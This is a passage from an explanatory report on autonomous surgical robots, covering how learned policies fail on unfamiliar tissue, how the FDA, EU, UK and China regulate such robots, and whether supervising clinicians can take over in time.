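**Bleeding** changes more than the colour of the picture. Blood pools, hides the tissue and keeps coming until somebody stops it, which red dye on a dead organ does not do. Even the change in appearance can defeat a policy. *SurgVIL* (2026) tested needle handling on a practice pad like the one used in training, and then on unfamiliar tissue. One of its models gave these results, in successes out of 20:

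| Training | Practice pad | Pig liver and gallbladder | Chicken breast with fake blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 robot demonstrations | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 robot demonstrations | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| 500 robot demonstrations and 500 from surgical videos | 17 | 10 | 4 |

Doubling the number of similar demonstrations made the robot slightly better on the practice pad and no better at anything else. Varied video helped a lot, and the best model in the study succeeded 14 times on pig tissue and 9 times in 20 attempts on chicken. That is real progress, and more data may well bring more, but a robot that fails more than half its attempts on chicken is nowhere near ready for patients.

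Breathing moves the liver, and the gallbladder with it, but the SRT-H team held both the organ and the camera still. The policy might follow a moving organ quite well, because it keeps receiving new images. The rabbit operations suggest that the problem of breathing can be overcome, at least for a task lasting half a minute.

**Unusual anatomy** led Hansen and colleagues at Johns Hopkins to exclude about 10% of the pig organs, for example because the artery crossed the duct or branched. Surgeons cannot turn away patients for this reason. The robot would have to recognise such anatomy and stop, but it has had no examples to learn this from.

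**Rare emergencies** are the hardest to cover with demonstrations. If a complication occurs in one operation in 200, a set of 34 operations has about a 16% chance of including at least one case. Researchers can stage a missed grasp, as the SRT-H team did, but they would need live animals to stage a torn artery. Wang and colleagues, in their proposal for an endoscopic assistant, give sudden bleeding as an example of what such a robot must handle. It has to find the source through blood or smoke, hold the tissue with one instrument and seal the vessel with another. They acknowledge that current systems cannot carry out a whole operation continuously.

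### Inspecting a policy in advance

A surgeon can look at a milling plan and see that a cut is too deep, but nobody can inspect a learned policy like this, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that have no individual meaning. Developers have to test the policy to find out what it does, and the convenient tests can give misleading results.

When Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs, the policies that imitated the surgeon most closely in the usual test were the least safe in a simulator, where their own movements affected what happened next. The usual test compares a policy's movements with recordings left out of its training. As the team let more of the vision network adapt to the surgical recordings, the error on this test fell from 0.152 to 0.142. But when the same policies operated in the simulator, the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously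 against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Counting dangerous movements was not enough to choose a design either, because a policy that does nothing makes no dangerous movements.

Simulators have their own errors. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* found only seven studies that tested the same task in simulation and on a real robot. In the worst case, the success rate was 50 percentage points lower on the real robot, and in another it was 10 points higher.

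Developers can make a policy easier to check by restricting what it may do. ArthroCut issues short commands to move, align or cut, and a separate filter blocks any cut attempted before a valid alignment. In the rabbit operations, the cutting current came on only if five conditions held, including that the instrument's jaws were closed and the operator had given permission. SRT-H's written instructions let a supervisor see which step it is attempting, but an instruction to clip the left tube does not show whether that is the correct tube.

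These restrictions do not require anyone to understand the network, so they are probably the most practical safeguard available now. However, few researchers use the stricter versions. The same review found explicit safety constraints, mathematical verification or tests designed around regulators' requirements in fewer than 3% of the applied studies.

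## How do regulators decide whether such a robot may be sold?

In the United States, a manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to sell a surgical robot. How much evidence it must provide depends on how risky the device is and whether something similar is already on the market. Autonomy matters only if it affects one of those two factors. As a result, robots that mill bone by themselves have reached hospitals through the same FDA process as robots that a surgeon steers.

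### The three US routes

The FDA puts devices in Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) or Class III (high risk). Surgical robots can reach the market in three main ways.

| Route | For | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A device similar to one already on sale, its predicate | That the two are substantially equivalent, usually with bench tests and sometimes with a clinical study |
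| De Novo | A new kind of device of low or moderate risk, with no predicate | That FDA's general rules, plus any special ones written for this kind of device, can keep it reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | A Class III device | That the device is safe and effective on its own evidence, normally including clinical trials |

A device is substantially equivalent if it has the same intended use as its predicate and works in the same way. It can also work differently, as long as the difference raises no new kind of safety question and tests show that the device performs as well as the predicate. The standard is relative, so a manufacturer whose robot matches an older one does not have to prove that either robot gives patients better results than surgery by hand.

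If FDA finds that a new device is not equivalent to anything on sale, the law puts it in Class III by default. The manufacturer can then apply for De Novo classification by arguing that the risk is only moderate. If FDA agrees, it writes special controls for that kind of device, such as required tests or warnings, and later manufacturers can use the device as a predicate.

Of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 44 reached the market through 510(k) and five through De Novo. FDA treated all of them as Class II, so none needed a PMA. The route had little to do with the level of autonomy. All three Level 3 robots had 510(k) clearance, and four of the five De Novo robots were at Level 1. The exception was the AquaBeam, a waterjet robot for the prostate. A device goes through De Novo when FDA has no existing category for it, which can be because its instrument is unusual just as easily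 as because it acts by itself.

### How ROBODOC got its clearance

ROBODOC, the TSolution One's predecessor, received US clearance in August 2008, 16 years after surgeons first used it. RegDataLab's *510(k) K072629* dates the application to September 2007, so the review took almost 11 months.

Integrated Surgical Systems' *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2008), the public part of the application, names three predicates: the Voyager (a robotic guidance arm), the Neuromate (a robot that works from a scan) and the da Vinci. The company compared ROBODOC with them on the use of scans, surgical plans, control software, registration and mechanical arms. The da Vinci matched ROBODOC on only the last three, because its surgeon works from a live picture without a pre-programmed plan.

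The comparison has no column for who moves the instrument during the operation, which is the most important difference between ROBODOC and the da Vinci. The summary further obscures this difference by describing ROBODOC as "under direct control by the surgeon". Yet the manufacturer promoted the difference publicly, calling ROBODOC the first active robot cleared for orthopaedic surgery, according to The Gray Sheet's *Curexo’s DigiMatch Robodoc*. If so, FDA could not have learned from any orthopaedic predicate what happens when a robot cuts bone by itself.

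FDA also had results from the company's tests on human cadavers and 20 greyhounds, in which the robot fitted implants more closely than surgeons did with hand rasps. In two US clinical trials that the company had also submitted, patients' scores for hip pain and function were equivalent after robotic and manual surgery. The 510(k) route can therefore include clinical testing. But the summary gives no complication rates, although Honl's trial had reported frequent dislocations five years earlier. The full application, which is not public, may have covered complications.

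### From the hip to the knee

In October 2019, FDA cleared the same robot for knee replacement. Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* reproduces FDA's letter and the manufacturer's summary, which show how a company extends a cleared design to a new operation.

Think Surgical used its own 2017 hip robot as the predicate, the device with which it compared the knee robot. The two had the same controls, planning workstation, robot arm and method of registration, and the company argued that the knee robot raised no new types of safety question. It also cited the Mako, a robot arm that surgeons guide by hand, which was already cleared for knee replacement.

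The cleared intended use is first-time knee replacement with one named brand of implant. Under the surgeon's direction, the robot "precisely implements the presurgical software plan," wording repeated from 2008.

The company tested cutting accuracy, software and electrical safety, and tried the whole procedure on cadavers. It also ran a trial of 115 patients at six US hospitals. The trial had no control group, so the company compared its results with published figures for surgery by hand.

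None of the 115 patients had any of the seven serious complications the company had chosen to count. The company had expected 7.6% to have at least one, based on published rates. This is good evidence that such complications were uncommon, though with 115 patients the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%. The trial also excluded people with severe deformities or previous open surgery on the same knee.

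The main measure of effectiveness was leg alignment. Fifteen knees (13%) were 3° or more away from the plan after three months, against 32% in a review of conventional operations. The company had aimed to halve the conventional rate, to 16%, and the observed rate was lower. But its statistical analysis supported only a 37% reduction with high probability, which would leave about 20% of knees misaligned. The 13% and 32% rates may not be strictly comparable either, because the review measured deviation from a straight leg and the trial measured deviation from each patient's plan.

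This is far more clinical evidence than most surgical robots have had, but the trial could not show that patients did better with the robot than they would have with a surgeon cutting by hand at the same hospitals.

The FDA cleared both the hip and the knee robots as "stereotaxic instruments". It cleared Monogram's knee robot in the same category after a 238-day review, according to the database entry *K242121*. The category is decades older than these robots. It was written for a rigid frame with a guide, which holds still while a surgeon inserts a probe into the brain, spinal cord or another part of the nervous system.

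### Predicate creep

A cleared device can itself become a predicate. Innolitics' *TSolution One Surgical System Model 210* lists a 2016 version of the hip robot as the predicate for the 2017 version, which served as the predicate for the knee version. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which a series of modest changes eventually produces a much more complex device that nobody has compared with the original.

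Suppose a manufacturer starts with a robot arm that the surgeon moves by hand. The next version holds its position when the surgeon lets go, the third moves to the starting point by itself, and the fourth makes the cut. Each version may look only slightly different from the one before, but by the fourth the surgeon is supervising the operation rather than performing it.

ROBODOC's maker combined predicates, without needing a long chain of them. It paired robots that worked from scans with a well-known robot that operated inside the body, and none of them had to match ROBODOC in every respect. Guarding against gradual change would not have been enough to catch this combination.

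The approved uses of a device can also expand over time. In December 2025, FDA cleared the da Vinci SP, a teleoperated robot, for removing breast tissue while keeping the nipple. In *Citizen Petition* (2026), Noorchashm, Paasche-Orlow and Simon, who run a campaign group for patients harmed by devices, asked FDA to withdraw that use. They argue that FDA relied on bench tests, cadavers and short-term trial results, although the outcome that matters in cancer surgery is whether the disease returns. A trial of the same operation was still following its patients. FDA had warned about robotic mastectomy in 2019 and 2021, but removed the warnings from its website in 2024. The petition presents only one side, but its main point about evidence is sound, because even when a robot removes the tissue cleanly, doctors need years to learn whether the cancer comes back as rarely as after open surgery.

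The best argument for 510(k) is that it lets manufacturers improve a proven design quickly. Think Surgical received clearance for another version of its knee system in December 2019, two months after the first, and Innolitics gives the review time as 29 days. For a later update that added a compatible implant, Innolitics mentions tests of cutting accuracy and a trial run on cadavers. Repeating the 115-patient trial for every new implant would have delayed a useful option and probably taught surgeons little about the robot. Slow reviews can also keep a known fault in use longer.

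Lee and colleagues see drawbacks to requiring PMA for everything. PMA takes much more time and money, which burdens small companies more than large ones, and manufacturers might neglect specialties with few patients. These objections are fair, but they are much less persuasive for an update that has the machine make the cut instead of the surgeon, because experience with the old version says little about the new one's main risk. FDA could keep quick reviews for new implants and ask for new clinical evidence whenever an update changes the surgeon's job.

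### Where FDA stood in August 2026

FDA has begun to warn manufacturers that adding autonomy may change a device's class. In the presentation of 4 August 2026 that listed Moon Surgical's camera arm among autonomous devices, Agler told developers that "what was a Class II device may require PMA" and advised them to contact FDA early. A company can ask for written feedback before it applies, and FDA aims to give it within 70 days.

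Agler starts from the risks that an autonomous function introduces, which the manufacturer must then reduce to an acceptable level. Agler's slides suggest user tests, bench tests, animal and clinical studies, accuracy measurements and validation of the algorithm. They do not specify which autonomous functions would need which tests, or at what point a robot would need premarket approval (PMA).

Autonomy alone does not put a device in Class III. Moon Surgical's arm moves the camera by itself and still received 510(k) clearance. Lee and colleagues mention speculation that robots at Levels 4 and 5 would need a PMA, but FDA has not made that a rule and has not yet had to decide the question for a robot at either level.

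In *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft paper from a society of keyhole surgeons, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues propose a firmer boundary. They would put any technology that can "independently initiate irreversible actions" in the highest of three risk tiers, which would require De Novo or PMA review and randomised trials. This criterion reflects surgeons' concerns better than a level of autonomy does. But the draft lists "semi-autonomous" systems in both the middle and the top tier, and its examples of high-risk technology include the Versius, which a surgeon controls throughout. A manufacturer could not yet use the draft to work out which tier a bone-milling robot belongs in.

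### The discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new content such as text or images. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA web page that introduces it, states that the paper "does not represent draft or final guidance". FDA also left open whether its existing legal powers would cover the paper's ideas. The comment period ended on 19 October.

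The FDA's discussion paper proposes a grid for judging risk. One axis is what the software does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four steps on this axis as giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision and acting fully autonomously. The other axis is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. In two of the paper's examples, reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the software acts without a clinician, but prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks as lower risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

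Unlike the autonomy scales, the grid separates independence from danger. Moon Surgical's camera arm and the TSolution One both act under supervision, so they would be at the same level of independence. They would be far apart on danger, because a surgeon can recover a lost camera view but cannot restore bone the robot has removed. However, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA did not explain how the grid relates to Classes I to III. A developer that knows where its device falls on the grid may therefore still not know whether it needs a 510(k) or a PMA.

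The paper would not apply to a robot that follows a fixed milling path, because such a robot generates no content. It is less clear whether it would apply to robots that learn. In SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins gallbladder robot, the high-level model produces written instructions, but the low-level model produces movements, and it is debatable whether those count as content. Whatever the legal answer, nobody can test a learned surgical policy on every arrangement of tissue it might encounter. FDA has the same concern about generative AI, where the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

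FDA's suggested answer is competency-based testing, an idea it took loosely from the way the medical profession examines and credentials doctors. It has two stages:

1. **Benchmarking.** The developer tests the finished device, rather than the AI model inside it, on a broad set of tasks without involving patients' care. Innolitics lists ten areas, which include recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, admitting uncertainty and giving the same answer when someone repeats a test.
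2. **Clinical confirmation.** The developer then checks the device in more realistic conditions. The options range from running it on past patients' records to a prospective trial, and one of them is the shadow mode that Shujaat also proposes. FDA would not require a prospective trial in every case.

Some of this would transfer easily to surgery. A robot's policy could watch a surgeon operate and propose its next movement, and researchers could compare its proposals with what the surgeon did. But the comparison would show only how the policy responds to situations that the surgeon created, the same weakness that Yee's team found in tests against recordings.

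The benchmarks also test whether systems that perform several steps on their own stop for human approval before an irreversible action. Stopping for approval would be simple for SRT-H, since the gallbladder stage has only two cuts. A milling robot removes bone continuously, so its one useful checkpoint comes before the cutter starts, when the surgeon confirms the plan and the registration.

### Less testing before sale, more monitoring after it

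The discussion paper also asks whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies build such devices and get them cleared, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the software in one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that no study would have predicted. Lenz notes that FDA has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to accept them in practice.

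Surgical robots need both trials before sale and monitoring afterwards. If a fault seriously harms one patient in 200, a trial of 115 patients has only about a 44% chance of including a single case. A 95% chance would require around 600 operations, and no manufacturer is likely to run a trial that large for every robot, so monitoring is the realistic way to find such a fault. But a trial of ordinary size would reveal a common problem, like the dislocations in Honl's trial, before many more patients suffered it. Guzman and colleagues add that there is often time for somebody to check wrong advice from diagnostic software, but not a wrong cut.

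Covington expects formal guidance to take months or years. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, but the main guidance documents took several more years, and companies meanwhile had to infer the agency's policy from the devices it cleared.

### Change plans for software

A manufacturer that retrains its robot's software may need a new clearance each time. To avoid this, it can ask FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Guzman and colleagues describe the three parts of a plan: the changes the company intends to make, the tests each change must pass, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without applying again. Moon Surgical has such a plan for training its camera arm to recognise more instruments. FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, according to Covington, before Congress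 had explicitly authorised them.

Change plans could speed up predicate creep, but US law includes a partial safeguard. If a new device's predicate has a change plan, FDA compares the new device with the version of the predicate it originally reviewed, before any changes under the plan, so a company cannot use unreviewed updates as a new starting point.

A plan works best when the company can describe the change precisely and measure whether it succeeded. Recognising another brand of grasper meets both conditions. For "better handling of bleeding", the company would first have to define which kinds of bleeding, in which patients, and what counts as success. A plan also has to keep the device within its intended use, so it would be a poor way to move a robot from proposing cuts to making them.

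If a robot's software is built on another company's general AI model, that company may update the model without asking the robot's manufacturer. The discussion paper asks how manufacturers could detect such updates and respond to them. A manufacturer could keep a fixed copy of the model, and there seems to be no good reason to do anything else for a robot that cuts tissue.

### Regulating the robot but not the surgeon

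The FDA regulates medical devices, while US states license the people who practise medicine. Federal law prevents the FDA from interfering with a doctor's decision to use a legally marketed device on a particular patient, even for a purpose the FDA has not cleared. The company, however, may advertise the robot only for its intended use. Hospitals decide which surgeons may use the robot, although the FDA can require the manufacturer to offer training.

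Responsibility is easy to divide as long as the surgeon makes the decisions. FDA checks that the robot cuts where planned, and the surgeon is responsible for the plan. Lee and colleagues report a concern that robots at Levels 4 and 5 would make medical decisions themselves and so might count as practising medicine, which FDA does not regulate. They want medical societies to help decide how to evaluate such robots.

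The concern seems overstated as far as FDA's powers go. Agler's own examples of autonomous devices include insulin pumps that adjust the dose and heart implants that detect and correct an abnormal rhythm. Both make decisions a doctor might otherwise make, and FDA regulates them as devices. It could likewise treat a robot's choice of where to cut as a function the manufacturer has to test.

Premarket approval from FDA would not by itself allow a robot to lawfully replace a surgeon, because state medical boards license human beings. Someone with a licence would still have to be responsible for the operation. FDA also reviews a robot for a defined use, whereas a surgeon's licence covers judgments that nobody listed in advance, including the decision not to operate. Neither FDA nor the state boards now have the rules that would be needed for a robot that chose its own patients.

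### Robots sold as wellness products

Some machines that touch the body avoid FDA review. Agler explains that the FDA does not actively regulate general wellness products, which must promote general health, pose little risk, stay outside the body and make no claim to diagnose or treat disease. Agler's examples are fitness trackers, sleep monitors and apps for stress or diet, none of which moves anything against the body.

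A massage robot sold for relaxation is the robot most likely to qualify for FDA's exemption for low-risk wellness products. Its maker would lose that exemption by claiming that the robot treats back pain, though the review might still be light. FDA puts therapeutic massagers in Class I and exempts them from 510(k) review, unless a new one works in a fundamentally different way. A robot that presses hard on the spine might fail the low-risk test whatever its maker claimed. The ARTAS hair robot cannot qualify, even though hair transplants are cosmetic, because it punches through the skin.

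### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, the manufacturer of a surgical robot hires a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has authorised to check devices. If the notified body is satisfied, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the robot and sell it throughout the EU without approval from a central agency. Robots certified under the older rules can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, if their manufacturers meet certain conditions.

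Every device needs a clinical evaluation, and the manufacturer must keep collecting clinical data after sale. The manufacturer can use evidence from an equivalent device, but it must show that the two match technically, biologically and clinically, and that it has enough access to the other device's data. The maker of a bone-milling robot, for example, could hardly claim equivalence to a da Vinci.

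EU law also puts a treatment device in Class III, the highest class, if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how it treats the patient. The regulation gives closed-loop systems and automated defibrillators as examples. A robot that examined tissue and chose where to cut might well fall under this rule, while one that only carries out a surgeon's plan probably would not.

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's approval. The manufacturer must then manage the quality of its training data, keep logs and design the system so that a person can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much and stop it. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028.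 The Act also allows a form of change plan, under which changes that the manufacturer specified in the original assessment do not require a new assessment.

The Act does not cover every autonomous robot, because its definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. The Act would probably cover Moon Surgical's trained camera software, but a conventional milling robot could cut bone by itself without falling under it.

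The **United Kingdom** still bases its device law on the older European rules. Manufacturers selling in Great Britain can have a UK-approved body assess a robot or rely on a CE mark. Under rules made in 2023, CE marks are accepted until mid-2028 or mid-2030, depending on which European law the device meets. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report problems. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so only device law would apply to a learning robot there.

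**China** generally treats surgical robots as Class III, its highest class, and the National Medical Products Administration reviews them centrally. The manufacturer submits test results and a clinical evaluation, which may include a trial in patients or a comparison with a similar device. A robot that is Class II in the United States can be Class III in China, but a Chinese Class III registration does not necessarily require as much evidence as an American PMA.

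Yakebot, the active dental robot, is approved in China and the EU but not in the United States. The company may never have applied there, so this does not prove that FDA is stricter. FDA did, after all, let a robot mill thigh bones by itself as early as 2008.

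## Can a supervising clinician take over in time?

The robots that now cut bone or other tissue by themselves work under a clinician who is there to step in if something goes wrong. The clinician usually has time to take over if the robot has already stopped or the problem develops slowly, but even an alert clinician may be too late if the instrument is moving towards a nerve a millimetre or two away.

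### What the supervisor does at each level

At Level 1, the surgeon is already moving the instrument, so there is nothing to take over. For example, a dentist who feels something wrong while using Yomi stops pushing.

A Level 2 supervisor compares the robot's movements with a clinician's plan. Before an implant robot starts drilling, the dentist must also check that landmarks in the mouth match the scan and that nothing blocks the cameras' view, according to *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*.

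At Level 3 the software proposes the plan, so the supervisor has to check it for mistakes before the robot starts. If the robot updates the plan during the cut, the supervisor must judge each update while the instrument is moving. At Level 4, the supervisor would approve the robot's choice and then mostly wait for it to signal that it needs help.

The autonomy scales do not specify how closely a Level 3 supervisor must watch. In cars, Level 3 means that drivers may do something else as long as they can take control when the car signals. Surgeons cannot use the TSolution One that way, because they have to watch for ligaments in the cutter's path. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) uses a single term, "supervised autonomy", for everything between shared control and full autonomy. A hospital rule that requires only "supervision" therefore does not establish whether the surgeon may look away.

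### How control changes hands

When the clinician stops the robot, the instrument may be inside a half-finished cut. To continue, the clinician needs to know how deep the instrument has gone, whether it is still turning and whether it can come out the way it went in. If the clinician stopped because the instrument seemed to be in the wrong place, they can no longer trust the picture on the screen and have to find the right position some other way.

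The type of switch affects what happens if the supervisor's attention lapses. Perceptive's crown robot has a dead man's switch, so the drill stops if the dentist faints. A robot that stops only when someone presses a button would keep going.

The robot may stop itself, for example because the cameras have lost the tracker, the force is too high or the patient has moved. The arm may then lock in place or go slack, and either can be dangerous. A moving patient can pull against an instrument held by a locked arm, and a slack arm may drop it. If the cameras have lost the tracker, the clinician may only need to clear their view. After excess force, someone has to find out what the instrument hit, and after a large movement the team may have to repeat the registration.

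The clinician can make these distinctions only if the robot displays the reason for the stop. Psychologists and surgeons from Berlin and Leipzig tested a related system, which switched off a hand-held milling tool when its tip reached the edge of a safe area. Fourteen medical students and new doctors used it on artificial skull bones. The tool also stopped for technical reasons, such as a blocked camera, and the participants had to look up from the microscope to find out why. The operation took an average of 100 minutes with the system and 64 without it. If most stops are harmless, a supervisor may learn to restart the robot without checking.

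Robots that ask the supervising clinician for help are still largely a proposal. The robot would have to detect that it could not handle the situation early enough to pause at a safe point, such as after clipping a duct but before cutting it. If it was holding tissue aside, it would have to keep holding it until someone else had a grip, because letting go could block the surgeon's view or tear something.

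Navab and Jiang (2026), in *Dyadic Partnership(DP)*, argue that systems in which surgeon and robot share control lack robust ways to pass it smoothly between them. They want the robot to show its next action, the alternatives, the expected results and how uncertain it is. A surgeon would need roughly this information at a handover, but reading it takes time. Wang and colleagues suggest showing the detailed reasoning only when the robot's confidence is low or the surgeon asks for it.

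Handovers can go very well when the team plans them. *Accuracy of robotic-assisted implant placement in second molars combined with step drills* (Yang, Xing et al., 2025) describes 16 patients in Shenzhen whose mouths left too little room for the Remebot robot to work as usual. The robot first drilled a hole 3.5 mm deep with a short bur. The surgeon then switched the arm to manual, which unlocked its joints, and guided the tip of a longer drill into the hole. The team reset the starting depth, and the robot drilled the rest. The implant tips ended up an average of 0.44 mm from their planned positions, and no patient had an adverse event.

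This worked because the hole held the drill in a known position and nobody was in a hurry. A surgeon who takes over in an emergency may have neither advantage.

### A time budget for a drill near a nerve

Suppose a robot is drilling into the lower jaw and should stop 2 mm above the nerve, but a fault keeps the drill moving. The following numbers are illustrative.

The drill advances at 1 mm per second. The dentist needs 1 second to notice the fault and 0.4 seconds to press the pedal, and the machine needs 0.2 seconds to stop. In those 1.6 seconds the drill travels 1.6 mm. If the hole was already 0.5 mm too deep because of positioning error, the calculation is:

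2 mm margin − 0.5 mm error − 1.6 mm travel = −0.1 mm

The drill has reached the nerve, although the dentist reacted promptly.

The assumptions are not especially pessimistic. Yang and colleagues in Shenzhen treat 2 mm as the conventional safety margin, and their largest error at the tip was 0.63 mm. In the Leipzig experiment, participants took about 0.6 seconds to press a pedal after hearing a tone when they had nothing else to do, and about 1.1 seconds while milling. A tone is also much easier to notice than a drill that has gone slightly too far.

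| Change to the design | Travel after the fault | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 mm | −0.1 mm |
| Machine stops in 0.06 seconds instead of 0.2 | 1.46 mm | 0.04 mm |
| Drill advances at 0.5 mm per second | 0.8 mm | 0.7 mm |
| Drill advances at 0.25 mm per second | 0.4 mm | 1.1 mm |
| Separate depth limit stops the drill in 0.06 seconds, with no human involved | 0.06 mm | 1.44 mm |

The Shenzhen team cites 0.06 seconds as the time a robot takes to respond to changes in resistance. Better brakes alone barely shorten a takeover, because the clinician accounts for most of the time.

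Slowing the drill adds little time if the robot does it only near the end. For a hole 10 mm deep, drilling the last 2 mm at a quarter of the speed adds 6 seconds. But the benefit may be smaller than the table suggests, because people sometimes notice an error only once it is large enough. If the dentist notices nothing until the drill is 0.8 mm too deep, the slowest drill would still travel 0.95 mm in total, which leaves 0.55 mm.

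A hard limit on the drill's movement helps most. In the Leipzig experiment, participants injured a large vein behind the ear in 3 of the 14 operations they milled without the automatic stop, and in none with it. But a limit set in software depends on the registration. If the tracker slips by 2 mm, the limit and the picture on the dentist's screen move with it, so the screen may still show a perfectly placed drill. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* warns that small slips of the tracker can go unnoticed in navigated surgery, which uses the same kind of tracking. A collar that physically limits the drill's depth would not depend on the tracker.

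A pause for approval removes the time pressure on the supervising clinician. For example, a dental robot could stop 2 mm short of its final depth while the dentist takes an X-ray. The pause is useful only if the dentist learns something new from it, because looking again at the same screen before pressing "continue" checks very little.

The Shenzhen team suggests that accurate robots might allow dentists to work with less than the usual 2 mm margin from the nerve. The margin covers positioning error, but it also gives the supervisor time to react, which is a reason for caution about reducing it. With a 1 mm margin and a 0.5 mm error, a drill advancing at 1 mm per second would reach the nerve in half a second.

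### Do supervisors notice that something is wrong?

Automation bias can lead supervisors to approve a bad plan before the robot starts. While the robot works, they can lose track of what is happening (a loss of situational awareness). Agler lists both among the FDA's concerns about autonomous devices.

Most experiments on automation bias involve doctors reading images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

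| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but wrong suggestions still badly misled the best readers. Other studies found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect AI feedback on X-rays lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

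Surgeons also rate AI too favourably, judging by a study reported in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*. Surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 difficult heart-surgery scenarios, then could change their ratings after seeing experts' answers. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.59% the other way. A surgeon who approves a robot's plan has a similar task, but usually has no expert answer to compare the plan with.

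*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews research on people who monitor machines, as a robot's supervisor does. Experts and novices both become complacent, and are more likely to when the machine is highly reliable. This makes the mammogram results more worrying. Almost a third of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, but a good surgical robot would fail far less often, so its supervisor would have much less reason to stay suspicious.

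In the Leipzig experiment, the researchers interrupted each operation to test the participants' awareness of it. Those using the automatic stop judged how close the tool was to delicate structures as well as the others did, but they answered fewer questions correctly about the patient's particular anatomy, averaging 1.0 out of 3 against 1.64. The participants were beginners, and they still held the tool. A surgeon who only watches might do worse because they have less to do, or better because they have more attention to spare.

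Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, tested takeover directly, but in a simulated car. They turned a da Vinci console into a driving simulator for 15 people with driving licences. While the car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds, the participants kept their heads out of the console and typed a text message. An alarm then signalled them to take control 3 seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. In half the scenarios, the pedestrian had stayed safely on the pavement.

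Participants first touched the controls after an average of 2.8 seconds in runs that ended in a collision and 2.7 seconds in runs that did not, so reacting quickly made no detectable difference to whether they collided. Understanding the scene may have mattered more, since participants who could answer more questions about their surroundings had fewer collisions in the last two of the four scenarios (correlations of −0.60 and −0.55). Across all four scenarios, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. Practice slightly improved awareness but not speed, and experienced drivers did no better than others.

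The study was small and had no comparison group of drivers who kept watching the road, but it is still a good reason not to judge a surgical supervisor by reaction time alone. If a surgeon hits the stop button in half a second but does not know which vessel the robot was cutting, most of the takeover remains to be done.

### What carries over from cars and aircraft

Takeover times measured in cars do not transfer to surgery. A surgeon watching a drill is not typing a message, so should react in less than 2.7 seconds, but the surgeon may hear no alarm and has much less margin for delay. During a one-second delay, the drill advances 1 mm and may not have that much room, whereas a car at 50 km/h may well have the 14 metres or so that it travels.

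Surgery also has an advantage over driving and flying, because a robot can often stop where it is while the surgeon works out what happened. This is safer in bone than in soft tissue, which can bleed during the pause, so a robot operating on soft tissue needs a supervisor who can act at once. This is one reason to be wary of using the good record of bone-milling robots to justify light supervision of robots that operate on the bowel or liver.

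Clinicians supervising a robot probably also tend to relax when it works well, since researchers have found this tendency in very different jobs. *The digital scalpel* points to autopilots, which made flying much safer but also weakened pilots' manual skills and awareness. Boredom may be less of a problem in surgery, because a robot cuts for minutes while an autopilot may fly for hours. That would change if surgeons supervised robots all day.

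### Supervising from a distance, or several robots at once

A surgeon using a da Vinci already sits 2 to 5 metres from the patient, according to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*. Even at this distance, *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* reports, surgeons can become so absorbed in the console that they lose track of the patient, the robot's arms and the team. The bedside staff can also lose concentration when the robot leaves them less to do. If the surgeon supervised from another building, those staff would be the only people who could see a robot arm pressing on the patient.

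An extra 0.2 seconds of connection delay would add only 0.2 mm to the drill's travel in the example above. A bigger problem is that a remote surgeon cannot finish the operation by hand. If robots failed as often as they did in the Singapore knee operations or Honl's hip trial, a hospital without a capable surgeon in the building would regularly have a patient with a half-cut bone and nobody to finish the operation. Remote supervision makes sense as a second opinion for a surgeon on site, but not yet as a replacement for one. Patients would probably agree, since everyone interviewed for *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected the surgeon to be physically present.

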